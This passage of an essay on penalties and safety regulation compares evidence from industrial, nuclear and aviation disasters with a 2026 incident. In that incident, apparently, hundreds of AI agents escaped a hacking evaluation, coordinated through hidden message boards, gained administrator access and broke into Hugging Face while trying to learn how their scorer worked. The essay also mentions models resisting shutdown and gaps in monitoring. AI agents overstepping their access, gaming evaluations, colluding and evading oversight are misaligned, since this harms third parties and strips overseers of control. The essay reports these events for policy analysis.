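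Even perfect compliance would therefore have left more than 80 percent of the deaths. If fines had cut the relevant violations by two-thirds, as at the paper mills, deaths would have fallen by roughly 9 to 13 percent. That reduction would be well worthwhile, but it is much smaller than the reduction in violations. The figures are old, and workplaces have changed. They also leave out any accidents that inspections prevent by making managers more careful in ways that no standard requires.

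The effect of a citation may also depend on the kind of violation. Since 1991, California has required employers to run an injury prevention program, which includes telling workers about risks and regularly checking the workplace for hazards. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, found that injuries fell by more than 20 percent in the two years after inspectors cited a business for breaking these practical requirements. But inspectors cited businesses for breaking them in only about 5 percent of inspections. In another 20 percent, they cited the employer only for not having a written program, and the average fine was $150.

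A 20 percent fall probably overstates the effect of the citations, since inspectors often arrive after a bad year and injury rates tend to drop afterwards anyway. The result still raises a concern about laws such as SB 53, because it is much easier to check whether a safety document exists than whether anyone follows it. According to ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2?*, businesses usually complied after inspectors cited them, but the share in violation at a first inspection was the same in 2007 as in 1993. Other employers evidently did not learn from a $150 fine as paper mills did from a $48,000 one.

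Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI in that its worst accidents are rare and catastrophic. Researchers have too few meltdowns to study, so they use lesser events. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) uses data from more than a thousand Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections to study violations and "abnormal occurrences", which are events the commission considers significant for safety.

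Feinstein's models account for violations that inspectors missed and for those that persisted from one inspection to the next. Without such a correction, a safe plant with a thorough inspector could have a worse record than a dangerous plant with a lax one. Ranking AI developers by their number of recorded violations or incidents would have the same problem. Bad management can also cause both violations and abnormal occurrences, so a fine that removed only the violations might not make a plant safer.

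A single violation can be a weak predictor of catastrophe. The Government Accountability Office reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found 12,170 violations at nuclear plants between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, or about 2,000 a year. No American reactor melted down in that period. At the end of 1986, the commission also had a backlog of 163 unresolved safety issues common to many plants, and it thought 32 of them posed a significant risk to the public. An operator could obey every rule and still be exposed to some of those dangers, because the commission had not yet decided what to require.

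### Chemical accidents outside the rules

The Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) is the best evidence on whether serious accidents come from broken rules, gaps in the rules or ignorance. The board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue rules or fines. It studied reactive accidents, in which chemicals decompose or react out of control. The mixture can heat up so fast that it bursts its vessel. One such reaction injured nine people at a New Jersey dye plant in 1998 and prompted the study.

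The Chemical Safety Board identified 167 serious reactive chemical accidents in the United States between 1980 and 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. The board considered both totals almost certainly too low because the records were poor. More than half of the accidents involved chemicals that neither of the two main federal rules on hazardous processes covered, according to the board's *Two-Year Staff Investigation Points to Gaps in OSHA and Industry Standards*.

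The gap came partly from how OSHA wrote its rule. The agency chose which reactive chemicals to regulate from a private fire-prevention group's ranking, according to the Center for Public Integrity. But the danger often depends on what a chemical is mixed with and under what conditions, so two unlisted substances can explode when combined. A rule that listed dangerous AI abilities one at a time would have a similar weakness if the danger came from a combination of abilities.

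Better enforcement of the existing rules could have prevented fewer than half of the accidents. It might have prevented far fewer, because the board's count shows that this minority involved a regulated chemical, but not whether the company had broken the rule.

Yet about nine in ten of the accidents that the board analyzed involved hazards already described in literature available to the industry. Where investigators had information about causes, 60 percent of accidents involved inadequate systems for identifying or analyzing hazards. The companies were usually like the developer in the grid example that never read the university group's paper on models evading shutdown. Some may have known about the danger and accepted it, but many seem not to have looked for it.

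The nine-in-ten figure probably makes the hazards seem easier to find than they were. After an explosion, investigators know which reaction to look up. Beforehand, a plant that uses 100 chemicals has 4,950 possible pairs to check, even without considering temperature or contamination. When records are poor, accidents with well-understood chemistry are also easier to recognize as reactive accidents, which could inflate the figure. Even if the true figure were six in ten, the hazard in a typical case could still have been known beforehand.

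A duty to search the literature and test for known reactions would suit the problem of reactive chemicals better than a larger penalty for explosions. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) voted 5–0 to recommend broader rules. Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals* reports that OSHA increased its efforts to make companies aware of the danger, and that the board replied that this was no substitute for revising the standard.

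### Applying the evidence to frontier AI

The paper mills' behavior seems a fair guide to how AI developers will treat simple process duties, since a developer knows whether it ran a test, much as a mill's operator knows what the mill discharged. Developers will probably carry out these duties if they see fines being imposed, even if the fines are not enormous. But delay hurts a company racing to release a model more than it hurts a mill adjusting its equipment.

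This evidence applies less well to the dangers of AI themselves. Most of these studies cover frequent, fairly modest harms in mature industries. An OSHA inspector can recognize an unguarded saw, and the owner can buy a guard. Inspectors have no comparable experience with AI models that resist instructions to stop, and developers may have no reliable way to fix them.

AI hazards also change faster than chemical hazards. OSHA's list of reactive chemicals was inadequate even though the chemistry stayed the same. Much of the knowledge about frontier models stays inside the companies that train them. The share of AI hazards that are new to science as well as to the firm is therefore probably higher than the one in ten that the chemical study suggests, though nobody has counted.

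Because there are only a few frontier AI developers, each would hear about a fine on another within hours. The effect on competitors might therefore be even stronger than among paper mills, but researchers would have very few firms to compare. Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a blackout in a given year, and a new penalty halves it. The penalty would prevent an average of one blackout every twenty years, and researchers would need several centuries of records to be reasonably sure that it had worked.

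Researchers could instead study smaller AI incidents, as Feinstein did with abnormal occurrences. This would be informative if small incidents and catastrophes have the same causes, but they may not. For example, a chemical plant can halve its hand injuries without reducing the risk of a reactor explosion.

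## Disasters that did not come from a calculated breach

Catastrophes are too rare for statistical studies like these, but investigators can reconstruct a single one in great detail. They can often use sworn testimony, memos and test records to establish who knew of a danger and what those people did about it.

A handful of famous cases can show how a disaster happens when nobody has decided that breaking a rule is worth the penalty, but they cannot show how often each cause occurs. *The Epistemic Value of Cautionary Tales* describes the many books about disasters, which often cover Challenger, Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Chernobyl. Writers choose these cases because they are instructive. An agency that followed its own rules and still had a catastrophe makes a more surprising story than a company that skipped an inspection to save money, and hardly anyone studies risky launches that ended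 safely.

### How NASA came to accept damaged boosters

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching, because the forecast was colder than for any earlier flight.

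Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, concludes that the Challenger disaster resulted from a mistake. She had set out to study misconduct, and NASA's managers at first looked like amoral calculators. The agency had won money for the shuttle from Congress by promising frequent flights that would earn fees from satellite companies. To keep to the schedule, its managers seemed to have overruled the engineers and broken rules about reporting safety concerns to their superiors. But Vaughan's sources, which included more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, showed that the acts a presidential commission had treated as violations conformed to NASA's procedures.

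Her explanation begins almost ten years before the launch. The engineers had predicted that the booster joints would not be damaged in flight. When a booster came back damaged, they first treated this as an increased risk. They then looked for the cause, usually found something peculiar to that flight, fixed it, and calculated that the joint could tolerate that kind of damage. On this basis they officially classed the boosters as an "Acceptable Risk" and recommended flying again. They compared the next damage with what they had already accepted, and no longer with their original prediction of no damage.

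Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. The grid model's developer could go through it too, first accepting a stop order that takes five seconds to work, then one that takes twenty, and eventually one that operators have to send twice.

Each decision seemed sensible at the time. The shuttle was a new design that NASA meant to reuse, so everyone expected to repair something after every flight. Most flights did not damage the boosters, and the damage that did occur seemed random. Vaughan thinks the engineers would have had a much clearer warning if the damage had appeared on every flight or suddenly grown worse.

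The schedule still mattered in her account. The engineers knew that the joints were working but did not fully understand why, and concern about cost and delay discouraged them from stopping flights for the long tests that might have explained it. But she thinks this pressure had influenced what seemed reasonable to managers and engineers before anyone compared costs and benefits. They also followed every procedure, which reassured them that their conclusions were right.

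NASA had people whose job was to challenge the engineers' reasoning before each launch, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers could challenge only the evidence that the engineers gave them. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that a large organization's division of labor hides information even when nobody intends to hide it. The one-page summary marked "passed" in the grid example would hide information in the same way.

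The night before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold weather by telephone. The booster engineers had rushed to prepare their charts before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. NASA managers found errors in the charts and criticized the argument unusually harshly. The contractor's representatives then left the line to confer, and its managers reversed the engineers' recommendation against launching. People at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people elsewhere had been expecting NASA to call off the launch.

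According to Vaughan, all but one of the contractor's engineers came away expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers charted temperature against booster damage for all the flights and found a clear relationship. The engineers had the same data that night, but nobody had thought to make the chart.

### Vaughan's three challenges to deterrence

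Vaughan uses the case to argue more broadly against relying on punishment to control organizations. She first argues that researchers have little evidence that managers calculate in the way deterrence requires. Studies have found that organizations under financial pressure break more rules, but these studies don't show how anyone decided to break them. People have relied instead on a few famous cases, such as the Ford memo that compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with the value of the lives a redesign would save. When the criminologist Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, he found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

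Surveys have not settled the matter. Researchers usually tell managers that some conduct is illegal, describe the possible consequences for them, and ask what they would do. Managers seldom get such a clear warning at work. Several employees' legitimate actions may together amount to a violation that none of them knows about.

The second challenge comes from sociology. People generally choose what seems rational to them, but their employer, profession and past decisions narrow the options they consider. A penalty makes one option less attractive, which does not help if nobody has thought of the alternative. A rational choice can also have results that nobody intended.

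The Challenger disaster raises the third objection. People who see their conduct as normal expect to benefit from it, so they have no reason to think about punishment. If the state punishes one manager, the next will face the same deadlines and incomplete reports. Vaughan adds that a fine can make matters worse by increasing the financial pressure that helped cause the problem.

The evidence supports some of these claims better than others. Grabosky's cases involved public bodies, which may calculate less than companies do because they have no profits to protect. Challenger was not really a test of deterrence, since no outside regulator had threatened to fine NASA for a dangerous launch. Vaughan goes too far in saying that penalties fail by definition once deviance has become normal. In one of her own examples, executives who fixed the price of heavy electrical equipment considered this normal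 in their industry but knew it was illegal, and people who know that can still fear prison. Her argument is much stronger where people see neither a violation nor a serious danger.

She would keep punishment, which can still hold people to account and compensate victims. But she would rather have regulators visit often enough to notice risks that insiders have stopped seeing. She would also let regulators order changes in how information moves through an organization, and require executives to set goals that their staff have the resources to meet. Some of these measures would be process duties, which a regulator could enforce with fines.

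### Whether NASA's managers knew enough

The philosopher Robert Allinson thinks the word "mistake" conceals a choice. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), his review of Vaughan's book on Challenger, he points out that NASA had picked the booster design ranked last of four for engineering. Erosion of the O-rings was itself a warning, because the design did not allow for any erosion. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, who compared the booster joint to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through, engineers cannot claim a safety factor of three just because the bridge is still standing.

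Allinson also objects that, on the night before the launch, the managers in effect asked the engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, which nobody could do with certainty. He argues that the people who wanted to risk seven lives should have had to show that flying was safe. Four of the contractor's managers overruled engineers who had unanimously opposed the launch, and nobody warned the astronauts about the O-rings. He thinks following the reporting rules is no excuse when the situation obviously calls for breaking them.

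The sociologist Charles Perrow came to hold a similar view. In a 1999 afterword to his book *Normal Accidents*, he complained that explaining Challenger by NASA's culture distracted attention from its managers' use of power. His later book *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) prominently features executives who knowingly make dangerous choices. If this is the usual pattern, there is more for sanctions to deter than Vaughan suggests, because an executive who overrides a warning is at least aware of it.

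Allinson has the better argument about responsibility, because people can be to blame for running a risk even if they sincerely thought it was small. But deterrence depends on what they believed, so Vaughan's evidence matters more there. On the four levels of knowledge, the people who decided to launch had accepted a risk that they recognized but badly underestimated. Their superiors knew less, and senior managers later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the engineers' resistance.

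A larger penalty for losing a shuttle probably would not have changed the decision to launch Challenger. Allinson reports that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while Feynman estimated 1 in 100 from the boosters' record. A $10 billion penalty would have an expected cost of $100,000 per launch to a manager who believed the first figure and $100 million to one who believed the second. NASA also already had much to lose from an accident, and after this one it did not fly another shuttle for 32 months.

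A penalty for managers who did not report the engineers' objection to their superiors might have worked better, though no rule required them to report it. They knew that the engineers objected, whatever they themselves thought of the risk, and passing this on would have taken almost no effort.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, although very little radiation reached the public.

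Perrow made Three Mile Island his leading example of a "normal accident", in which small faults combine in a way nobody could have predicted. Downer (2010) explains the reasoning in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. Every large plant has blocked filters, stuck valves and warning lights hidden by tags. None of these faults is alarming alone, but in a system with millions of parts they can combine in billions of ways. Some combinations will be disastrous, especially where the parts affect each other in complicated ways and too quickly for people to intervene, so the only sure protection is not to build such systems.

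On this view, a larger penalty could not have made the operators see the danger in time. It might have persuaded the company not to build the plant, as Shavell's work on judgment-proof firms implies, if the company expected to pay for the damage. Perrow himself did not think most disasters were of this kind, and he did not count Challenger among those that were.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, blamed the accident mainly on people and institutions. It found that the industry and its regulator had come to equate meeting regulations with being safe. The rules had grown so numerous and complicated that complying with them drew attention away from safety. For example, Time's 1979 article on the findings, *Energy*, reports that the operators' training met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standards, but that the investigators considered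 those standards shallow and inadequate for responding to the accident.

A heavier fine for inadequate training would therefore have achieved nothing, because the company had complied. The Kemeny Commission still wanted strict standards, but it recommended that the industry also set and police its own because meeting the government's requirements does not guarantee safety.

The accident was also less of a surprise than Perrow's account suggests. In September 1977, a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That incident did not become a serious accident because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos asking it to give operators clearer instructions, but no warning had reached the people running Three Mile Island by the time of the accident. The sociologist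 Andrew Hopkins has questioned whether this was a normal accident at all, and the Ohio incident strongly supports his doubt.

According to Time, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed fining Metropolitan Edison, the operator of Three Mile Island, $155,000 for safety violations, the most the law allowed. The clean-up cost about $1 billion, more than 6,000 times as much. If the prospect of losing a reactor did not make the company prepare for a stuck valve, a fine of ten times the legal maximum probably would not have either.

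Metropolitan Edison had broken rules at Three Mile Island, and larger fines might have prevented some of the breaches. For instance, someone had left two valves closed, which blocked the backup water supply in the first minutes of the accident. But the Kemeny Commission concluded that this had no significant effect on the outcome, except by adding to the operators' confusion. A requirement to investigate near misses and send the findings to every similar plant would have had a much better chance of preventing the meltdown. A fine could have enforced that requirement, as long as someone checked that the plants received the findings.

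### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On April 28, 1988, an 18-foot section of the cabin roof tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. Metal fatigue had weakened the aircraft, and Boeing's engineers had believed that fatigue could not cause such a large rupture.

The engineers had good reasons, according to Downer. They had divided the aircraft's skin into panels about ten inches wide, with metal straps along the edges. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn and open a small flap, releasing the air safely. The design could tolerate a 40-inch crack, and the engineers thought no crack could grow from invisible to that length between inspections. They had tested a section of fuselage through 150,000 pressure cycles, twice the number they expected in service, without producing a major crack. They had also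 driven two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, and it had torn as they predicted.

The aircraft over Hawaii differed from the one in the laboratory. It was 19 years old, the glue between its metal sheets had bonded badly, and salt water had got in and corroded them. Tiny cracks formed around neighboring rivets and then suddenly joined into one crack that was too long for the straps to stop.

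Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one that happens because a well-founded belief about a technology turns out to be wrong. He developed the idea further in *737-Cabriolet* (2011). Engineers cannot test every combination of age, climate and manufacturing fault, so they must judge which differences matter, and some of those judgments will be wrong. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that even the most rigorous assessment can contain undetectable errors.

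The British sociologist Barry Turner had reached a more hopeful conclusion in the 1970s. He found that disasters usually build up over a long period in which somebody notices warning signs but the organization does not act on them. One of his cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Three years earlier, a local engineer had warned in writing about the danger to the school. People could in principle prevent disasters of this kind, though Turner knew how hard that can be in practice. Larger fines would not have applied to the Aberfan heap before the slide, because Britain had no law on the stability of waste heaps.

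Downer replies that a warning sign may be recognizable only afterwards, because before an accident it can be indistinguishable from the many small irregularities of a system that works. This is a good reason to distrust hindsight. It applies more to the 737, where nobody had predicted that the cracks would join up so fast, than to Aberfan, where people had written letters naming the hazard and the school.

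Even Aloha is a mixed case, as Downer partly concedes. The industry already knew that some early 737s had badly bonded skins that tended to crack. The National Transportation Safety Board criticized the airline's maintenance program, although the airline insisted that it had met every federal requirement. A passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but told nobody. Scientists did not know how quickly such cracks could join, but a good inspector could have found the cracks themselves. A larger penalty for the accident could not have corrected Boeing's theory, but fines for poor inspections might still have saved the aircraft.

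Epistemic accidents also tend to recur until somebody discovers the cause. In 1954, a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up from metal fatigue, and because investigators could not work out the cause, a second broke up the same way within about four months. After Aloha, engineers changed how they maintained aging aircraft, and there has been no similar accident since. Punishment cannot prevent the first accident from an unknown hazard, but it becomes useful once investigators publish the cause, because any airline that then ignores the danger has been warned.

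Civil aviation could learn from crashes because each one did limited damage and manufacturers changed their designs slowly, so old lessons still applied. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative technologies. Few technologies are more innovative than frontier AI, where developers replace their models within months.

Downer admits that companies could use the idea to escape blame, and that he has no simple test for telling which accidents are epistemic. Some are easy to classify, however. After a panel blew out of another Boeing 737 in January 2024, Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* treated the accident as a simple and preventable manufacturing or maintenance error. Engineers could explain it without revising any theory of how metal behaves.

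### Firm rules

In *Risk-management and rule-compliance* (2011), Hopkins draws on accidents in hazardous industries to argue that experts should assess risks in advance and turn the results into firm limits that everyone has to obey. He argues that companies should not leave the people nearest the danger to weigh each risk as it arises, because commercial pressure affects their judgment.

The Challenger disaster supports his view in one respect. The night before the launch, the booster engineers proposed a minimum temperature of 53°F, which was the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. If NASA had adopted that limit a year earlier, managers who followed all its other procedures would probably have followed this one too. The engineers would not have needed to persuade them that night with hastily prepared charts.

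In 1985 NASA formally restricted shuttle launches because of the O-rings, then waived the restriction for flight after flight. A firm limit needs someone who isn't responsible for the schedule to decide on exceptions. A regulator with the power to suspend launches could have done that.

Three Mile Island fits Hopkins's argument less well. The operators cut back the emergency cooling partly because they had been trained to avoid overfilling one part of the system. A heavier penalty for disobeying would have made them more likely to cut it back. Before the Aloha accident, nobody could have written a rule about cracks joining up, because nobody expected them to. A strict rule on corrosion might still have grounded the aircraft, because an inspector who found corrosion would not have needed to know that the cracks were about to join.

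## What caused the AI incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is the most thoroughly examined AI incident so far, though the Challenger disaster was examined more thoroughly. OpenAI, a team of outside researchers and the State of California have each published an account of it.

Several hundred of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) worked together on the July 2026 break-in, apparently to cheat on the hacking test they had escaped from. Whether a penalty could have prevented the break-in depends on what OpenAI's staff knew in the two months before it and how they decided to respond.

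### The warnings before the break-in

Most of the known sequence of events comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another when they faced tasks they could not complete, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. By May 26, some of them had reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging notes. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain what it did with the information.

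On Saturday, June 27, a security tool flagged activity inside OpenAI's research network. The on-call staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using an internal software service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary, and it continued. The agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, though OpenAI does not say that the staff knew this.

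The agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on July 4. The next day, responders found evidence that an intruder had taken control of it. They took the service offline, and over two days they fixed the vulnerability and reported it to the software's maker. The evaluations restarted on July 7. By July 8 agents had internet access again, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

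KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. The company announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. After another internal alarm on July 19, OpenAI's staff looked at the agents again, and on July 20 they realized the agents were probably the intruders. OpenAI told the public a day later.

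Press accounts sometimes treat these events as one. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. According to OpenAI, however, one team saw the behavior during training in May, and the on-call staff let an evaluation continue a month later. Nobody has shown that the on-call staff knew what the first team had seen.

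### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says nobody intended the agents' behavior and that it came from an unusual combination of circumstances. Some of the test exercises were impossible, the agents did not give up, and messages from other agents drew them away from their own tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

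Part of this was a strictly unknown hazard. OpenAI had tested the closed environment in which it ran the agents, but they got out through software flaws that nobody had reported before. Even without knowing about those flaws, though, OpenAI had reason to suspect that the environment was not secure, because agents had already reached the internet in May.

OpenAI published two slightly different judgments of those early warnings on the same day. It writes in the technical report that with hindsight some of them "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the shorter article that they "should have", which is closer to admitting fault. The article adds that the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although the on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin,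 2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The appeal to hindsight has some merit. An alert about hacking is less worrying during a hacking test, and OpenAI describes cheating by AI models as a common problem in training and testing. Staff who saw it every week could have come to treat it as normal, much as NASA's engineers did with damaged boosters. This is a guess, however. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue. OpenAI ran its investigation with outside lawyers, assisted by the security firm CrowdStrike. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers in this position often limit what investigators write down, though nobody has shown that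 this happened here.

The decision not to monitor the tests is harder to excuse as a mistake visible only in hindsight. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It used the software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

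Executives may also have known that it was missing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times had seen messages, but its statement that OpenAI added no security measures comes from the employees, whom it did not name.

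Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI companies, compares the episode to the Ford Pinto, though nobody has produced anything like Ford's memo. If the report is accurate, it is the best public evidence that OpenAI accepted a risk instead of overlooking one. But the employees warned about monitoring, and the quoted passages do not show that they told the executives agents were escaping. An executive who believed the test environment was sealed might have thought unmonitored tests there were fairly harmless.

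### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

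The instructions permitted only one approach to each exercise. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but took part anyway. They were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

This is useful evidence about the models, but the investigators did not try to establish whether OpenAI had been careless. OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, which left out what the internal team saw in late May. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the starting date as July 7, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from then or later.) OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly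 about what the agents did and why, and excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, so they used AI agents to read most of the material. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the agents but was not confident it would have caught any. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth around $400,000.

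OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report before publication. METR says that, apart from the deletions marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its staff knew the report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their findings. Regulators who depend on voluntary reports face the same problem as investigators who depend on invitations.

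Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. METR does not say whether the researchers knew this in May or learned it from the investigation in July, which would matter considerably to OpenAI's defense.

One of the investigators later wrote a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If the attack surprised someone who studies AI misbehavior professionally, probably few people predicted an attack of this kind. But that investigator was not at OpenAI in June to see the alarms. A company can expect agents to get out of a test again even if it doesn't foresee 700 of them attacking another company together.

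### California's lawsuit

On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to the company that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its documents. California sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, deliberately without the safeguards it gives its public products, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and it blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations, which the state makes "on information and belief", meaning it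 believes they are true but may not yet be able to prove them.

The complaint makes two claims about what OpenAI knew. The first is that OpenAI knew its models could be dangerous without safeguards. This is hardly in dispute, since OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The second is that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that its agents were escaping and might attack somebody. The state alleges that the company "ignored or missed" the signs. That wording leaves open the question that matters most for deterrence, which is whether OpenAI saw the signs and accepted the risk, or missed them because it was badly run.

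OpenAI's technical report contains stronger evidence that the July attack was foreseeable. Twice in May, agents used other people's credentials to get into Hugging Face accounts, once to look for a missing file and once to create a page of their own. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the second episode to the attack. If anyone in charge had known about either episode at the time, they could hardly have called an intrusion into Hugging Face unthinkable. But OpenAI may have discovered both only when it searched its old records after July.

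California's complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. It says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. It also says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, the state wrote the complaint without seeing the internal emails and chats that could settle what OpenAI's managers believed.

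OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. His first point is partly right, as the other incidents of 2026 show, but it is a limited defense because a danger that every lab has identified is easier to foresee.

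The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair and unlawful business practices, and on public nuisance law, which the state is applying to conduct that it says endangers the public. Neither was written for AI. State officials had already decided that the intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. If the court accepts the state's argument, existing law already covered the hazard. But a law deters managers only if they expect it to apply to them, and in June 2026 few people would have expected a nuisance suit over an internal test.

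The size of the penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million people misled about safety, each would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants the court to order changes in how the company operates and make it give up profits from the practices at issue, which may worry OpenAI more than the fines.

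### Whether a larger penalty would have changed the decisions

A larger expected penalty would most plausibly have changed the decision to leave the tests unmonitored. If the Times is right, executives knew about the gap, and OpenAI had the software to close it. But no specific rule seems to have required monitoring, and OpenAI seems to have had less to lose by going without it than by accepting a delay.

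As with the six-week stop test, a fine for failing to monitor the tests would have worked better than a penalty for the harm. Suppose monitoring would have cost $10 million in computing and lost time, and the executives put the chance of a serious escape at 1 in 1,000. Even if monitoring removed the whole risk and punishment was certain, the penalty for an escape would have had to exceed $10 billion to make monitoring worth the cost. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine for running the tests unmonitored would have had to exceed only $20 million.

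The second condition failed in late May because the people who could have changed the later tests apparently did not see the hazard. Similarly, in the grid example, the engineer's report never reached the release committee. A heavier penalty for break-ins would have helped only if it had already persuaded OpenAI to set up a reliable way to pass such warnings to the people who could act on them. A duty to tell a named executive about any unauthorized internet access would have been more direct, because the team knew what it had seen.

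The choice on June 27 is harder to classify. The on-call staff saw the behavior but probably did not think it was dangerous. OpenAI was able to stop the evaluation, since it began doing so on the day of the July 19 alarm. But it has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a run, so the on-call staff may have been unsure of their authority. Even a large fine on a company affects weekend staff mainly through the company's instructions to them. OpenAI's instructions did not lead the staff to stop the run, so a threat of punishment would have had to change those instructions before June to affect their choice.

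The leaders who dealt with the July 5 outage took it seriously, but they seem to have treated it as a software fault they could fix. The larger problem was that the agents kept looking for ways out. After closing one route, the leaders had little reason to expect another escape, like the managers in the earlier example who thought their unstaffed cut-off was working. A larger penalty might have led the leaders to spend a few more days asking questions before the restart, but it is less likely that they would have learned what the on-call staff had learned on June 27.

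Commercial pressure could have contributed to the restart. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the tests, went on sale on July 9, two days after the tests resumed. However, no published evidence connects the two dates, and the internal model that caused most of the damage was not for sale.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to prevent an escape. Between July 13 and July 19, the agents attacked the company's network and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. It is therefore hard to believe that OpenAI had carefully weighed the risk and decided to take it. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted quickly and at some expense, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the internal model. The public evidence best supports the view that OpenAI was organizationally incompetent in the weeks before the attack, and that its executives may earlier have accepted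 the risk of weak monitoring.

### The other incidents

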